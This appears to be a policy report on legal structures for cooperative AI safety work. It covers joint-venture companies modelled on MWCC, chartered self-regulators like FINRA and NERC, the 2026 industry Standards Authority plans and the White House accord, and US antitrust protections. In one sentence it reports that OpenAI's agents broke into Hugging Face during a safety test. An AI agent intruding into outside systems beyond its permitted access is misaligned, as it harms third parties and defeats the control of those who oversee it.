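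The founders of the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC) started work before the company existed. They notified the government of a joint venture in August, and ExxonMobil led the engineering with a team of 100 from all four firms. They created the company in December. The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2011) records it as a Delaware LLC, and MWCC describes itself as not-for-profit. It had an interim system ready by the following February. AI labs could also start under a contract and move the work into a company once they had agreed on its terms.

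Six more oil firms, including BP, had joined MWCC by the end of March 2011. All ten members had an equal share and an equal vote, according to its chief executive, Massey (2011), in *Marine Well Containment Company*. Under the plan in the LSU Center for Energy Studies' *The Marine Well Containment System* (2010), each member would be responsible for its proportionate share of development and operating costs, and full-time managers would report to a board of members. Massey told Congress in his *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"* (2011) that he was on loan from ExxonMobil. A Shell chief scientist sat on the executive board, according to BOEMRE (2011), then the offshore drilling regulator. Companies that didn't join could pay to use the equipment, one well at a time.

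The founders had a strong reason to hurry, because the government had halted deepwater drilling after the spill and then asked operators to show that they could contain a blowout. GAO's *Subsea Well Containment* found that every operator covered by the new rule that had since received a drilling permit had a contract with MWCC, a rival group called HWCG, or both. No government requires an AI lab to belong to a shared laboratory before releasing a model. MWCC's task was also easier to specify than research, since most of its equipment adapted existing technology.

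### The owners' agreement

An LLC agreement has to set out many rules that a statute provides for a corporation, so it is usually long. The agreement for Falcon Global Holdings (2018), which owned a fleet of vessels, has at least 55 pages before its schedules. The schedules cover each owner's capital account, the vessels to bring back into service, dealings with the owners' other businesses, and the board. AI labs would need similar schedules for chips, models and people.

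The labs could write a narrow purpose clause that limits the laboratory to measuring and reducing severe risks. They could also bar the laboratory from selling models, much as SEMATECH's charter barred it from selling chips. If the clause said only "research on AI", a majority of the owners could turn the laboratory towards making models more capable.

Cash is the simplest contribution to specify. Each lab promises a fixed sum for a fixed number of years, perhaps with capital calls up to a stated limit. Computing power is harder, because a lab that owes $50 million of it could value its chips at twice what they cost to run and supply only half as many hours, perhaps on its oldest machines. A promise of a set number of hours on a named type of chip, with a guaranteed place in the queue, is much harder to evade. Used equipment can also count if the owners agree on its value. According to ExxonMobil's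 announcement, BP supplied underwater equipment as part of its plan to join MWCC.

A lab's employment contract usually gives the lab whatever its employees invent, so an employee on loan who also signs the joint company's contract may promise the patent rights to the same invention twice. A Stanford University researcher had agreed to assign future inventions to Stanford, then visited the biotech firm Cetus and signed a form that assigned them to Cetus immediately. A federal appeals court held that the Cetus form took priority, and Stanford lost again in the Supreme Court in 2011. To avoid such a conflict, each lab that owns the joint company would have to give up its claim in writing before its employees started work there.

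The clause on model access must specify which models the company can test, how long before release, and whether its researchers may turn off safeguards and examine the models' internal workings or only send them questions. It must also override each lab's usual ban on using its models to build competing products. Anthropic relied on its own ban when it cut off OpenAI's access in 2025. If an owner could suspend access during an unrelated dispute, it would have power over the whole research programme.

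The company would own what its staff discovered, and every owner would get a permanent free licence. Unlike MCC, it could also offer free licences to outsiders. Each lab would keep the technology it brought with it. Improvements to that technology are harder to handle. If the company's researchers improved Google's monitoring software using Google's own code, for example, the agreement would have to specify whether Anthropic could use the new version.

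Each owner would normally appoint a director (in an LLC, a manager) and could replace that person at will. Each owner could also veto certain decisions, called reserved matters, which would include the budget, new owners, large debts, a change of purpose and a sale of the company. These vetoes protect each owner from the others but also let it obstruct them. The founders would do well to leave research topics and the release of findings off the list, because an owner embarrassed by the research would most want to block those.

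Six owners with equal votes can split three against three, and one veto can stop a decision that the other five support. The agreement could send a deadlock to the labs' chief executives for 30 days, then to a mediator, and finally to an independent chair with a casting vote. Last year's budget needs to continue in the meantime, or a lab could cut off the company's funding by refusing to agree to a new budget. If these steps fail, an owner can ask a Delaware court to dissolve the LLC, on the ground that nobody can reasonably run it as the agreement intended.

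The labs need a deadline for reviewing research before the company publishes it. An owner might have 30 days to ask the company to remove the owner's trade secrets, or longer if it has a flaw to fix, but it would have no power to change the conclusions. Findings that could help someone build a weapon need a separate review by specialists, who might decide to keep them secret permanently. The agreement also has to cover how an owner can leave and what it must still pay.

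### A director with two loyalties

Under Delaware law, a director owes the joint company the same duty even if everyone knew that she also worked for one of its owners. *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) involved two directors of UOP who were also executives of its majority owner, Signal. They used UOP's information in a study which found that buying the remaining shares at any price up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal. Signal paid $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that Signal had not dealt fairly with UOP's minority shareholders.

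Suppose six labs own a safety company equally, and each appoints one director. A researcher at the company finds a short prompt that makes Lab A's newest model give usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The director Lab A appointed knows that her employer could lose many customers if the safety company warns the public. But the safety company exists to reduce such risks, and as one of its directors she must not help conceal one. She would have to declare her conflict of interest and leave the vote to the other directors.

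The other five directors work for Lab A's competitors, which might gain if the news got out. The public benefit statute protects directors when they balance competing interests, if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person could approve. None of the six directors is clearly disinterested, so they could lose this protection in the kind of case the company was set up to handle.

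The owners can avoid much of this by agreeing on a procedure in advance. It could require the head of research to tell Lab A within a day and let two independent directors decide whether to warn the government. After Lab A repairs the flaw, or after 90 days at most, the company could publish a summary without the prompt.

The subsidiary needs a separate rule for confidential information. Delaware courts generally let an owner see what its director sees, if everyone understood that the director represented that owner. Without a confidentiality clause, a report to the full board about a flaw in Lab A's model could reach five rival labs, including their sales teams. Those labs need to know whether their own models have the same flaw, but the subsidiary can test for it without telling them what it found at Lab A. An LLC agreement can keep the report from directors appointed by Lab A's competitors.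 In a corporation, directors have strong rights to see company records, so the board might have to give the matter to a special committee.

Lab B's director might also read about the researcher's method in a board paper and realise that it would make a good commercial product. Directors generally can't take a business opportunity that belongs to the company, either for themselves or for their employer. But all six labs do their own safety research, and none would join if the joint company could claim every safety feature they launched. Delaware lets a corporation give up its interest in specified kinds of opportunity in advance, and an LLC agreement can do the same. A sensible waiver would let each lab use what it developed or learned independently, but not what its director learned from serving on the board.

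An LLC agreement could go further and abolish the duty of loyalty. Lab A's director could then vote to suppress the finding purely for Lab A's benefit, unless another clause forbade it. After the CityMD ruling, the other owners could not count on a judge to intervene. Labs that choose an LLC for its flexibility would be wise to keep the duty and write specific exceptions.

### Is a joint company worth the trouble?

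MWCC's founders committed $1 billion before forming the company. The Frontier Model Forum would need more than 300 years to collect that much at its 2025 revenue. Money the owners have paid in belongs to the company, so a lab that loses interest can't simply take it back. A lab can still break a promise to pay later, so the size of the first payment matters.

Having one company employ the researchers and own the results also helps. The company can promote a researcher for an embarrassing finding, and a university that wants to use a testing method doesn't have to ask six labs which parts they own.

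Negotiating all this would probably take a long time. The oil firms formed MWCC less than five months after announcing it, but they couldn't resume deepwater drilling without a way to contain a blowout. The Forum's members, under no such pressure, needed about a year just to settle the scope of their information-sharing agreement.

The need to price each newcomer's share can also keep a joint company small. MWCC stayed open to any company operating in the Gulf, but AOG Digital's *MWCC Partners with W-Industries On A Multi-Million Dollar Project* later listed nine members, one fewer than in 2011. HWCG, a looser group built around one service company's equipment, had 24 operators of various sizes. MWCC also served non-members for a fee. A joint AI company could similarly sell tests to smaller developers, though they would have no say in what it studied.

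Bellcore and MWCC both show that owners don't have to run a joint company for profit. But Bellcore's owners collected hundreds of millions of dollars when they sold it, and the prospect of such a sale can make a board less willing to give research away. The founders could reduce this temptation by agreeing at the start that any proceeds from a sale would fund more safety research.

All the owners also bear the consequences of the company's mistakes, since a lawsuit like the one MCC lost can endanger every project they have paid for. Limited liability does not protect a lab from claims over its own conduct. If Lab A received the warning about its model and did nothing, a victim's lawyers could use the company's files to prove that it knew about the flaw. Lab A's lawyers might therefore advise it not to join, although the same files would give it a strong incentive to fix the model.

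## What would a government charter add, and why did the 2026 plans go private?

A government charter can force companies to join a body, obey its rules and help pay for it, while private founders can bind only the companies that sign. In 2026 Google and others proposed a chartered body for frontier AI modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. A White House draft order stalled, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to found their own body without a government supervisor.

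### What only a government can give

Suppose five of six labs agree not to release any model that fails a test for help with biological weapons. The sixth refuses to sign, releases a model that would have failed, and wins customers from the others. The five can't sue it for breach of contract because it never signed. If they agree to stop doing business with it, it may be able to sue them under antitrust law. A statute could solve the problem by making it illegal for any lab to release a frontier model unless the lab belongs to the body and the model passes the body's tests.

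According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), American bodies of this kind have compulsory membership, industry funding, and a supervising agency that can direct or veto what they do. Their rules have the force of law. Congress has used this design for brokers, futures traders, the power grid and horse racing.

A charter can also secure the body's income. A company can leave the Frontier Model Forum and stop paying once its three-year commitment ends, but a broker that stops paying FINRA can lose the right to do business. The law also gives some protection from lawsuits. Federal courts have held that firms can't claim damages from FINRA for the way it regulates them, and some conduct under close federal supervision falls outside antitrust law.

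In return the body has to accept the supervisor, which can reject its rules, overturn its decisions and punish it for neglecting its duties.

### FINRA and the brokers

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a nonprofit whose members are the more than 3,000 brokerage firms it regulates. Congress first allowed such associations in 1938. FINRA was formed in 2007, when a brokers' association merged with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong.

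FINRA's staff draft new rules, its board approves them, and FINRA files them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC publishes each proposal for comment, then approves it if it is consistent with the securities laws. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them on its own initiative.

The process for disciplining a firm is longer. If FINRA's staff accuse a firm of overcharging customers, a hearing panel decides the case first. The firm can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

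Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 industry governors on FINRA's board. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm. Brokers therefore have a large say in their own regulation but can't outvote everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum's board, by contrast, has no directors from outside the member companies and the Forum itself.

### NERC and the power grid

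The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes technical rules for the high-voltage grid, such as how far trees must be from power lines and how utilities must protect their control systems from hackers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC in the United States.

NERC is especially relevant to the AI plans because it began as a voluntary body. Utilities founded it in 1968, after a large blackout in the north-east, and for more than thirty years it relied on persuasion. On 14 August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators traced it to Ohio, where a utility had let trees grow into its lines. They also found that companies had broken several of NERC's rules, but NERC could not fine them.

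Congress made reliability rules compulsory only in 2005, after a disaster persuaded it to act. In 2006, FERC chose NERC to write them, and the first ones became binding in 2007. NERC already had engineers, committees and written rules, so the government could give legal force to an organisation that worked.

| | FINRA | NERC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | Owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid |
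| Who writes the rules | Staff draft them and the board approves | Industry engineers draft them, companies vote, and the trustees adopt them |
| Who gives final approval | The SEC | FERC |
| Can the supervisor write a rule itself? | Yes | No, but it can order NERC to propose one and send back a poor proposal |
| Who hears appeals | A council inside FINRA, then the SEC, then a federal court | NERC, then FERC, then a federal court |
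| Who sits on the board | Public governors, with a minority from industry | Trustees independent of the power companies, plus the chief executive |
| Who pays | Member firms, through fees | Electricity users, through a charge that FERC approves |

Thomas would combine the two supervisors' powers for AI. The supervising agency could ask the new body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. He reasons that a self-regulator left alone will write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. Companies have a reason to keep working on rules if they know the government may otherwise write the next one.

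He also borrows from NERC's technical committee, where industry experts can report new risks directly to the board. Each lab would name safety officers, who would sit on a similar committee and might need a licence from the body to sign off a test. A safety officer who lost an argument with her managers would have colleagues at other labs to consult and a credential that other employers would recognise.

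### Why the government has to approve the rules

The US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to a private group, a rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine. Its main source is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal agree on wages and hours with the miners and impose those terms on the rest of the industry. The Court rejected the law because it allowed companies to regulate their competitors. In 1940, the Court upheld a replacement law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

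Chartered regulators have followed the same pattern since then, with private experts proposing rules and the government giving them legal force. Courts still disagree about how much control the government needs. In 2020 Congress created a private authority for horse racing and let the Federal Trade Commission approve or reject its rules, but not rewrite them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that this gave the government too little control. Congress then gave the commission power to change the rules. The same court later accepted that part of the law but objected to the authority's enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts upheld the amended law. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider the cases.

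FINRA tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast internal procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that this was probably unconstitutional, because the firm would go out of business before the SEC could review the decision.

An AI body could easily face a similar problem. Suppose it discovers that a newly released model gives working instructions for attacking water systems, and orders the lab to withdraw the model that afternoon. The lab could use the reasoning in the Alpine case to argue that the order has no force until a government agency has had a chance to review it. Congress would need to provide for very quick review, or leave emergency orders to the agency. Thomas chooses something close to the second option. His private body would carry out examinations and impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervising agency would keep its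 resources for suspensions and heavy fines.

Government approval also brings political control. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and Thomas expects any supervisor to follow the party in power. He would protect the private body by giving it a board whose members the president couldn't remove and by limiting the supervisor's powers. The supervisor could edit rules only on listed subjects, would have to give reasons, and could be taken to court. These limits might conflict with the nondelegation doctrine if judges decided they left the supervisor too little control.

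A purely private body avoids all these constitutional problems. Its members accept the rules by contract, so it exercises no government power, but it can't bind anyone else.

### Chartered research bodies

FINRA and NERC need compulsory powers because the companies they regulate would sometimes prefer not to comply. A shared laboratory has less use for such powers because no statute can make a frontier lab send its best researchers. MCC's history suggests that the members of a compulsory consortium would send mediocre ones instead.

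Access to models is an exception, because a statute could make it a legal duty. Outside evaluators now need a company's permission, which comes with a non-disclosure agreement and covers one release at a time, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. A legal duty to provide access might be more useful to a research body than any power to set rules, since a lab could no longer end an awkward study by switching off an account.

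Governments more often give research bodies money, which they can take away. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required the US Commerce Department to establish a national semiconductor research centre as a consortium with industry. The act did not name an organisation to run the centre, and the department arranged for a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run it. By January 2025 the Biden administration had promised Natcast billions of dollars over several years.

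In August 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the department would take back $7.4 billion intended for Natcast, which he called a slush fund for Biden loyalists. The department also argued that its previous leaders had set up Natcast illegally, because federal law bars an agency from creating a corporation to act for it without authorisation from Congress. Natcast soon laid off most of its staff. The centre remained in the statute, but Natcast, which employed its researchers, had lost nearly all its income.

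A clear charter from Congress would have removed the legal argument against Natcast, but not the political one. A research body with its own statute still needs continued funding. SEMATECH survived the end of its federal money because its members kept paying. Natcast also had member companies, but their fees were small compared with the federal award.

California has protected a research body much more firmly. In November 2004, its voters created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine to fund stem-cell research, which the federal government restricted at the time. They wrote the institute into the state constitution and authorised $3 billion in bonds to pay for it, so a new governor could not simply cancel the money. Opponents' lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007, and the institute had to begin work on loans. It survived the lawsuits, and in 2020 voters narrowly approved another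 $5.5 billion.

The institute's board had 29 members, many of them from universities and research centres that applied for its grants. A 2012 Institute of Medicine review recommended changing the board to reduce these conflicts of interest. So a constitutional charter can protect a body from politicians but still leave it open to influence from people who expect to benefit. Such a charter also gives companies little control. If AI labs asked California's voters for a safety institute, it would be a state agency with, at most, some board seats for industry.

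### How the federal plan stalled

In April 2026, Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had worked at the White House budget office, proposed a federally supervised AI regulator modeled on FINRA. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google followed in June with their own plans for federal AI regulation. According to Thomas, Google's plan copied FINRA's structure under the name FARO.

The Commerce Department had recently used export controls to make Anthropic switch off its model Fable 5 after release, as Thomas recounts. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, but a lab planning its next release could not know what would trigger another.

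On 14 July Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a standards body led by the United States. Labs would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. The process would be voluntary at first. Once it had proved effective, models would have to pass before they could be released in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

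Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator under the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Thomas doubted the choice of supervisor because the SEC, though it knows more than anyone about overseeing self-regulators, has neither the expertise nor the security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He preferred to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models. OpenAI's June paper also cited CAISI's expertise.

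Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom had been senior AI officials in the US government, accepted the FINRA form but thought it left the hardest problems open, including secrecy. A FINRA examination has never produced information that was itself a national security asset, but a test of a frontier model might reveal a new way to break into a power station. A body with early access to every lab's models would also be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen and colleagues proposed three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, findings shared only with the lab, and classified details.

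Another problem was that nobody yet knows how to test these models reliably. Nguyen and colleagues advised certifying a lab's processes, along with continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model on one date means little after the model changes. They also wanted the new body to say plainly that its early results were provisional. FINRA's examiners can compare a broker's records with a settled rule, but an AI examiner may first have to develop the test.

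The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but it had stalled by September. Stan's September report on the Standards Authority says the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, while 李 says it stalled after public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Both could be true, because officials may have withdrawn their support when the two executives objected.

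According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government did anything more. If so, the three labs went ahead with the part they could do themselves because the federal plan was no longer available, not because they chose a private body over a chartered one.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing. Pressure had also grown after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, during a safety test. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that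 the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not seem to have announced a launch.

### What the Standards Authority would do

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would turn labs' existing promises into specific practices, in addition to its work on pre-release testing, incident reports and auditors, according to 李 and to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

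Turning promises into practices could be the most valuable of these jobs, because each lab now decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient under its frontier framework. A common standard would let an outsider check whether two labs that made similar promises were doing similar things.

The planners have not settled whether the Authority should test models itself, which depends partly on how much CAISI can do. Some members of the planning group think CAISI has too few resources and want tests in addition to its own, but they had not decided how to divide the work. A private tester would be freer to pay high salaries. Thomas puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. But CAISI's staff can work with classified information about real threats, and a private body would need the government's help to do the same.

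Nguyen and colleagues would keep testing away from any industry body. In their design, separate organisations would define what "safe" means, build the shared testing tools, and carry out the evaluations. Labs could help build the tools, but institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations, perhaps with the research organisation RAND handling national security and a civil-liberties group handling rights. The three jobs would also have separate funding.

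金融界 reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming the Authority's chief executive. He was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z before advising the Trump White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026. 李 lists other candidates under discussion for the top posts: the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the investor David Friedberg, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden.

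The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he would have a clear conflict of interest whenever the Authority dealt with OpenAI. The planners had not yet contacted everyone on the list, and some may no longer be candidates.

The companies have not announced the Authority's legal form, budget, voting rules or means of enforcement, so the comparison with FINRA is somewhat overstated. Like FINRA, the Authority would have a private staff and industry funding. But FINRA's power comes from the law that requires brokers to join it and from the SEC, which backs its rules. With neither a membership law nor a regulator's backing, the Authority would be an industry association with a more ambitious agenda than the Frontier Model Forum's.

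### The White House accord

President Trump hosted AI executives on 29 September, five days after the report on the Standards Authority. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the resulting document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

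Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and form a board committee to review the results. The controls include monitoring what models can do and giving staff enough authority to stop a model from hacking into other systems. The accord is voluntary. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The accord's text also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

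The accord did not mention dates. The companies agreed on some at a later meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the list:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
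| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He supervised FINRA when he led the SEC from 2017 to 2020, but he has no comparable powers over AI labs.

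The accord creates no shared body. Each company will hire its own auditor and set its own minimum standards, and there is no agreed definition of a qualified auditor. The Standards Authority could fill these gaps, because its planned jobs include certifying auditors and writing common standards. But the first auditors will probably start work before the Authority exists, and a company that has just signed a contract with an auditor may resist a later rule that disqualifies that auditor.

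The government did persuade a different group of companies to sign:

| Company | In the Frontier Model Forum | Signed the accord | Planning the Standards Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | No | Yes | No |

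Huang and Zuckerberg had opposed the draft executive order, but both signed the accord at the White House. A president can evidently bring reluctant companies together without a statute, though it probably helped that the accord required so little of them.

### The argument over self-regulation

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have particular reason to worry because they can't add monitoring to a model or withdraw it after release, as a lab that keeps its model on its own servers can. A standard based on those safeguards might exclude open models even when they are no more dangerous than closed ones.

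李 reports that the planners did not expect to assess Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round, but might do so later if those developers' models became capable enough. This spares those companies some cost. It also means that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would write the first standards with little experience of the problems those companies face, and that anyone joining later would do so after the main choices had been made.

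A federal charter would not necessarily be fairer to outsiders. Thomas would start with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 calculations, a threshold that only a handful of models met in July 2026. Foreign firms would have to follow the rules without a vote, and companies that run open-weight models would answer to the government supervisor without taking part in the private body. But while the Standards Authority's members would set their own threshold, Thomas would have the supervisor set and update it, because existing members would be tempted to set it in their own favour.

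Critics also expect the founders to go easy on themselves. Nguyen and colleagues compare a testing body that depends on labs' money to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debts they rated. Many of those debts turned out to be far riskier than their ratings indicated. Nguyen and colleagues have some doubts even about FINRA, where public governors hold a majority, because governors can acquire new ties to the industry after they take their seats.

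On enforcement, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the danger, Duball reported. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating a new organisation, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem. That suspicion is understandable given the Forum's missing advisory board.

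Defenders of the private approach reply that it can start now. Congress was deadlocked over AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rapid progress had made his own task force's report obsolete. Zuckerberg described the accord as a beginning, not the only thing the companies would ever do. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways but acknowledged that it left other questions unanswered.

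Another argument for self-regulation relies on rivalry between labs. Thomas points out that safety rules burden some labs more than others, so for almost any rule, some lab will want its competitors held to it. Engineers at a rival lab are also more likely than a civil servant to notice that a test result looks too good. This argument is stronger for a chartered body, where a complaint can lead to a penalty, than for a voluntary one, which the accused company can leave.

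Independence from government also has value. An administration that can disable a model through export controls could also press a supervisor to approve a friendly company's model or delay an unfriendly one's. A private body in which no official has a vote would find it easier to refuse. It could also start with rules that are useful even when voluntary. If three large labs report accidents in the same format, their reports become comparable even if nobody else joins. Getting labs to follow a rule that delays a profitable release would be much harder. For years, while NERC had no power to punish its members, they broke rules that were expensive to follow.

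### A bridge through the Defense Production Act

Thomas thinks only legislation can create the full version of the body he proposes, because only Congress can compel membership and make its rules binding. In the meantime, he suggests using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies and services for national defence. Section 708 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competing companies.

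The procedure has several safeguards. The official in charge must first find that there is a threat to national defence or to preparations for it. Government representatives attend the meetings where companies negotiate the agreement. The attorney general must conclude that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose, and the government publishes that conclusion. The agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it. Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence if someone sues them under antitrust law.

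The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to let competing firms coordinate the supply of protective equipment and other medical goods during the pandemic. Public discussions began in May, and the agreement took effect in August.

For AI, the president would sponsor an agreement under which labs founded an early version of the self-regulatory organisation. The organisation would write guidelines for testing models and send them to CAISI for approval. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that followed the approved guidelines. If Congress later passed a statute, it could recognise an organisation that already had staff and working rules, as it did with the grid. Thomas expects labs to join early because the first members would shape rules that are likely to last.

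The agreement could also help research by naming the permitted exchanges, such as test results for unreleased models. That would give the labs' lawyers the clearer guidance that the Forum's director has asked for.

This route would still leave the sixth lab free to stay out. If the government refused to buy its products, that would hurt a company with large government contracts but barely affect one that sells to consumers or gives its models away. The plan also needs support from the same White House where the draft order stalled, and a later president could abandon it as easily as Lutnick abandoned Natcast. Its practical advantage over the draft order is that it would not require a new regulator, the part of the order that Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed.

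## How do antitrust and tax law treat each form?

US antitrust law generally lets rivals do research together, and it limits the damages they can owe if sued, provided they notify the government of the project. It offers no such protection for an agreement to train or release models more slowly. How the law applies depends mostly on what the labs agree to do, so choosing an association over a company changes little for antitrust, though it matters more for tax.

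### Why a new legal body doesn't remove the risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal per se, so defendants can't argue that theirs did no harm. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Customers and rivals who prove a loss can recover three times its amount plus their legal fees, and can collect the whole sum from any one defendant.

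Joint safety work raises antitrust questions because it can affect things on which labs compete, such as when a model comes out and what it can do. Setting up a separate company to do the work doesn't remove those questions. The Supreme Court has held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other, because they are in effect one business, but that reasoning doesn't cover a company owned by rivals. The teams of the National Football League set up a company to license their logos. After it gave Reebok an exclusive licence for hats, a hat maker that had lost its own licence sued. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Court held that the teams still competed with each other, so the company's licensing decisions were agreements among them.

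Owners have more freedom to set prices for what the company itself sells. Texaco and Shell combined their refining and petrol businesses in the western United States, and in *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006) the Court held that the joint company could set a price for its own petrol without committing a per se offence. A shared AI laboratory could similarly set a price for its tests, but its owners couldn't use its board meetings to agree on the price of their chatbot subscriptions.

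Nonprofit status does not shield a body from antitrust liability. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a nonprofit, writes safety codes for boilers. Volunteers on one of its committees, including an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device, arranged for an official letter suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe. The leading firm's sales staff then used the letter against the rival. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had gained nothing from this. Of the three forms, only a chartered body can get real immunity, and only if a statute or an agreement under the Defense Production Act provides it.

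### What the NCRPA protects

The main U.S. protection for joint research is the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (NCRPA). Congress passed the original version in October 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004.

The definition of a joint venture covers any group of activities by two or more parties to run experiments, do theoretical analysis, develop or test basic engineering techniques, build and test prototypes, or collect and exchange research information. The parties can set up a laboratory, keep the work confidential, and patent and license the results. They can form the venture by contract, without creating a company.

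The Act then excludes several activities from the definition:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, prices or marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need
- restricting what the members sell or provide, apart from sharing the venture's own products and licensing its inventions
- dividing a market with a competitor
- restricting what the members produce outside the venture
- restricting the members' other research, unless this is reasonably necessary to stop someone misusing the venture's secrets or a member's

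An excluded activity isn't automatically illegal. It just gets no help from the Act, so a court judges it under ordinary antitrust law.

Activities inside the definition get three benefits. A court can't treat them as illegal per se and must apply the rule of reason, considering competition in research as well as in products. Defendants who win can recover their legal fees if the claim was frivolous or in bad faith, which winning defendants in antitrust cases normally can't do. And if the venture has notified the government, a successful plaintiff gets only actual damages, with interest and legal fees, instead of triple damages. If customers proved that a joint project cost them $200 million, the labs would owe $200 million plus interest and fees if they had filed a notice, rather than $600 million plus fees.

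The Department of Justice says that the first two benefits apply automatically and that only the limit on damages requires a notice. One member files this notice with the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of the written agreement that forms the venture. The notice must name the members and describe the venture's nature and objectives. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The limit on damages begins on publication, or after those 30 days if the agencies are late. The rest of the filing stays confidential.

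The government or anyone else can still sue after labs file a notice, because the notice is not an approval. It protects only activities within its scope, and only against claims filed after it takes effect. If labs filed a notice for a project on detecting deception in models and later began exchanging release dates, they would be exposed to triple damages for that exchange.

### How MCC kept its protection

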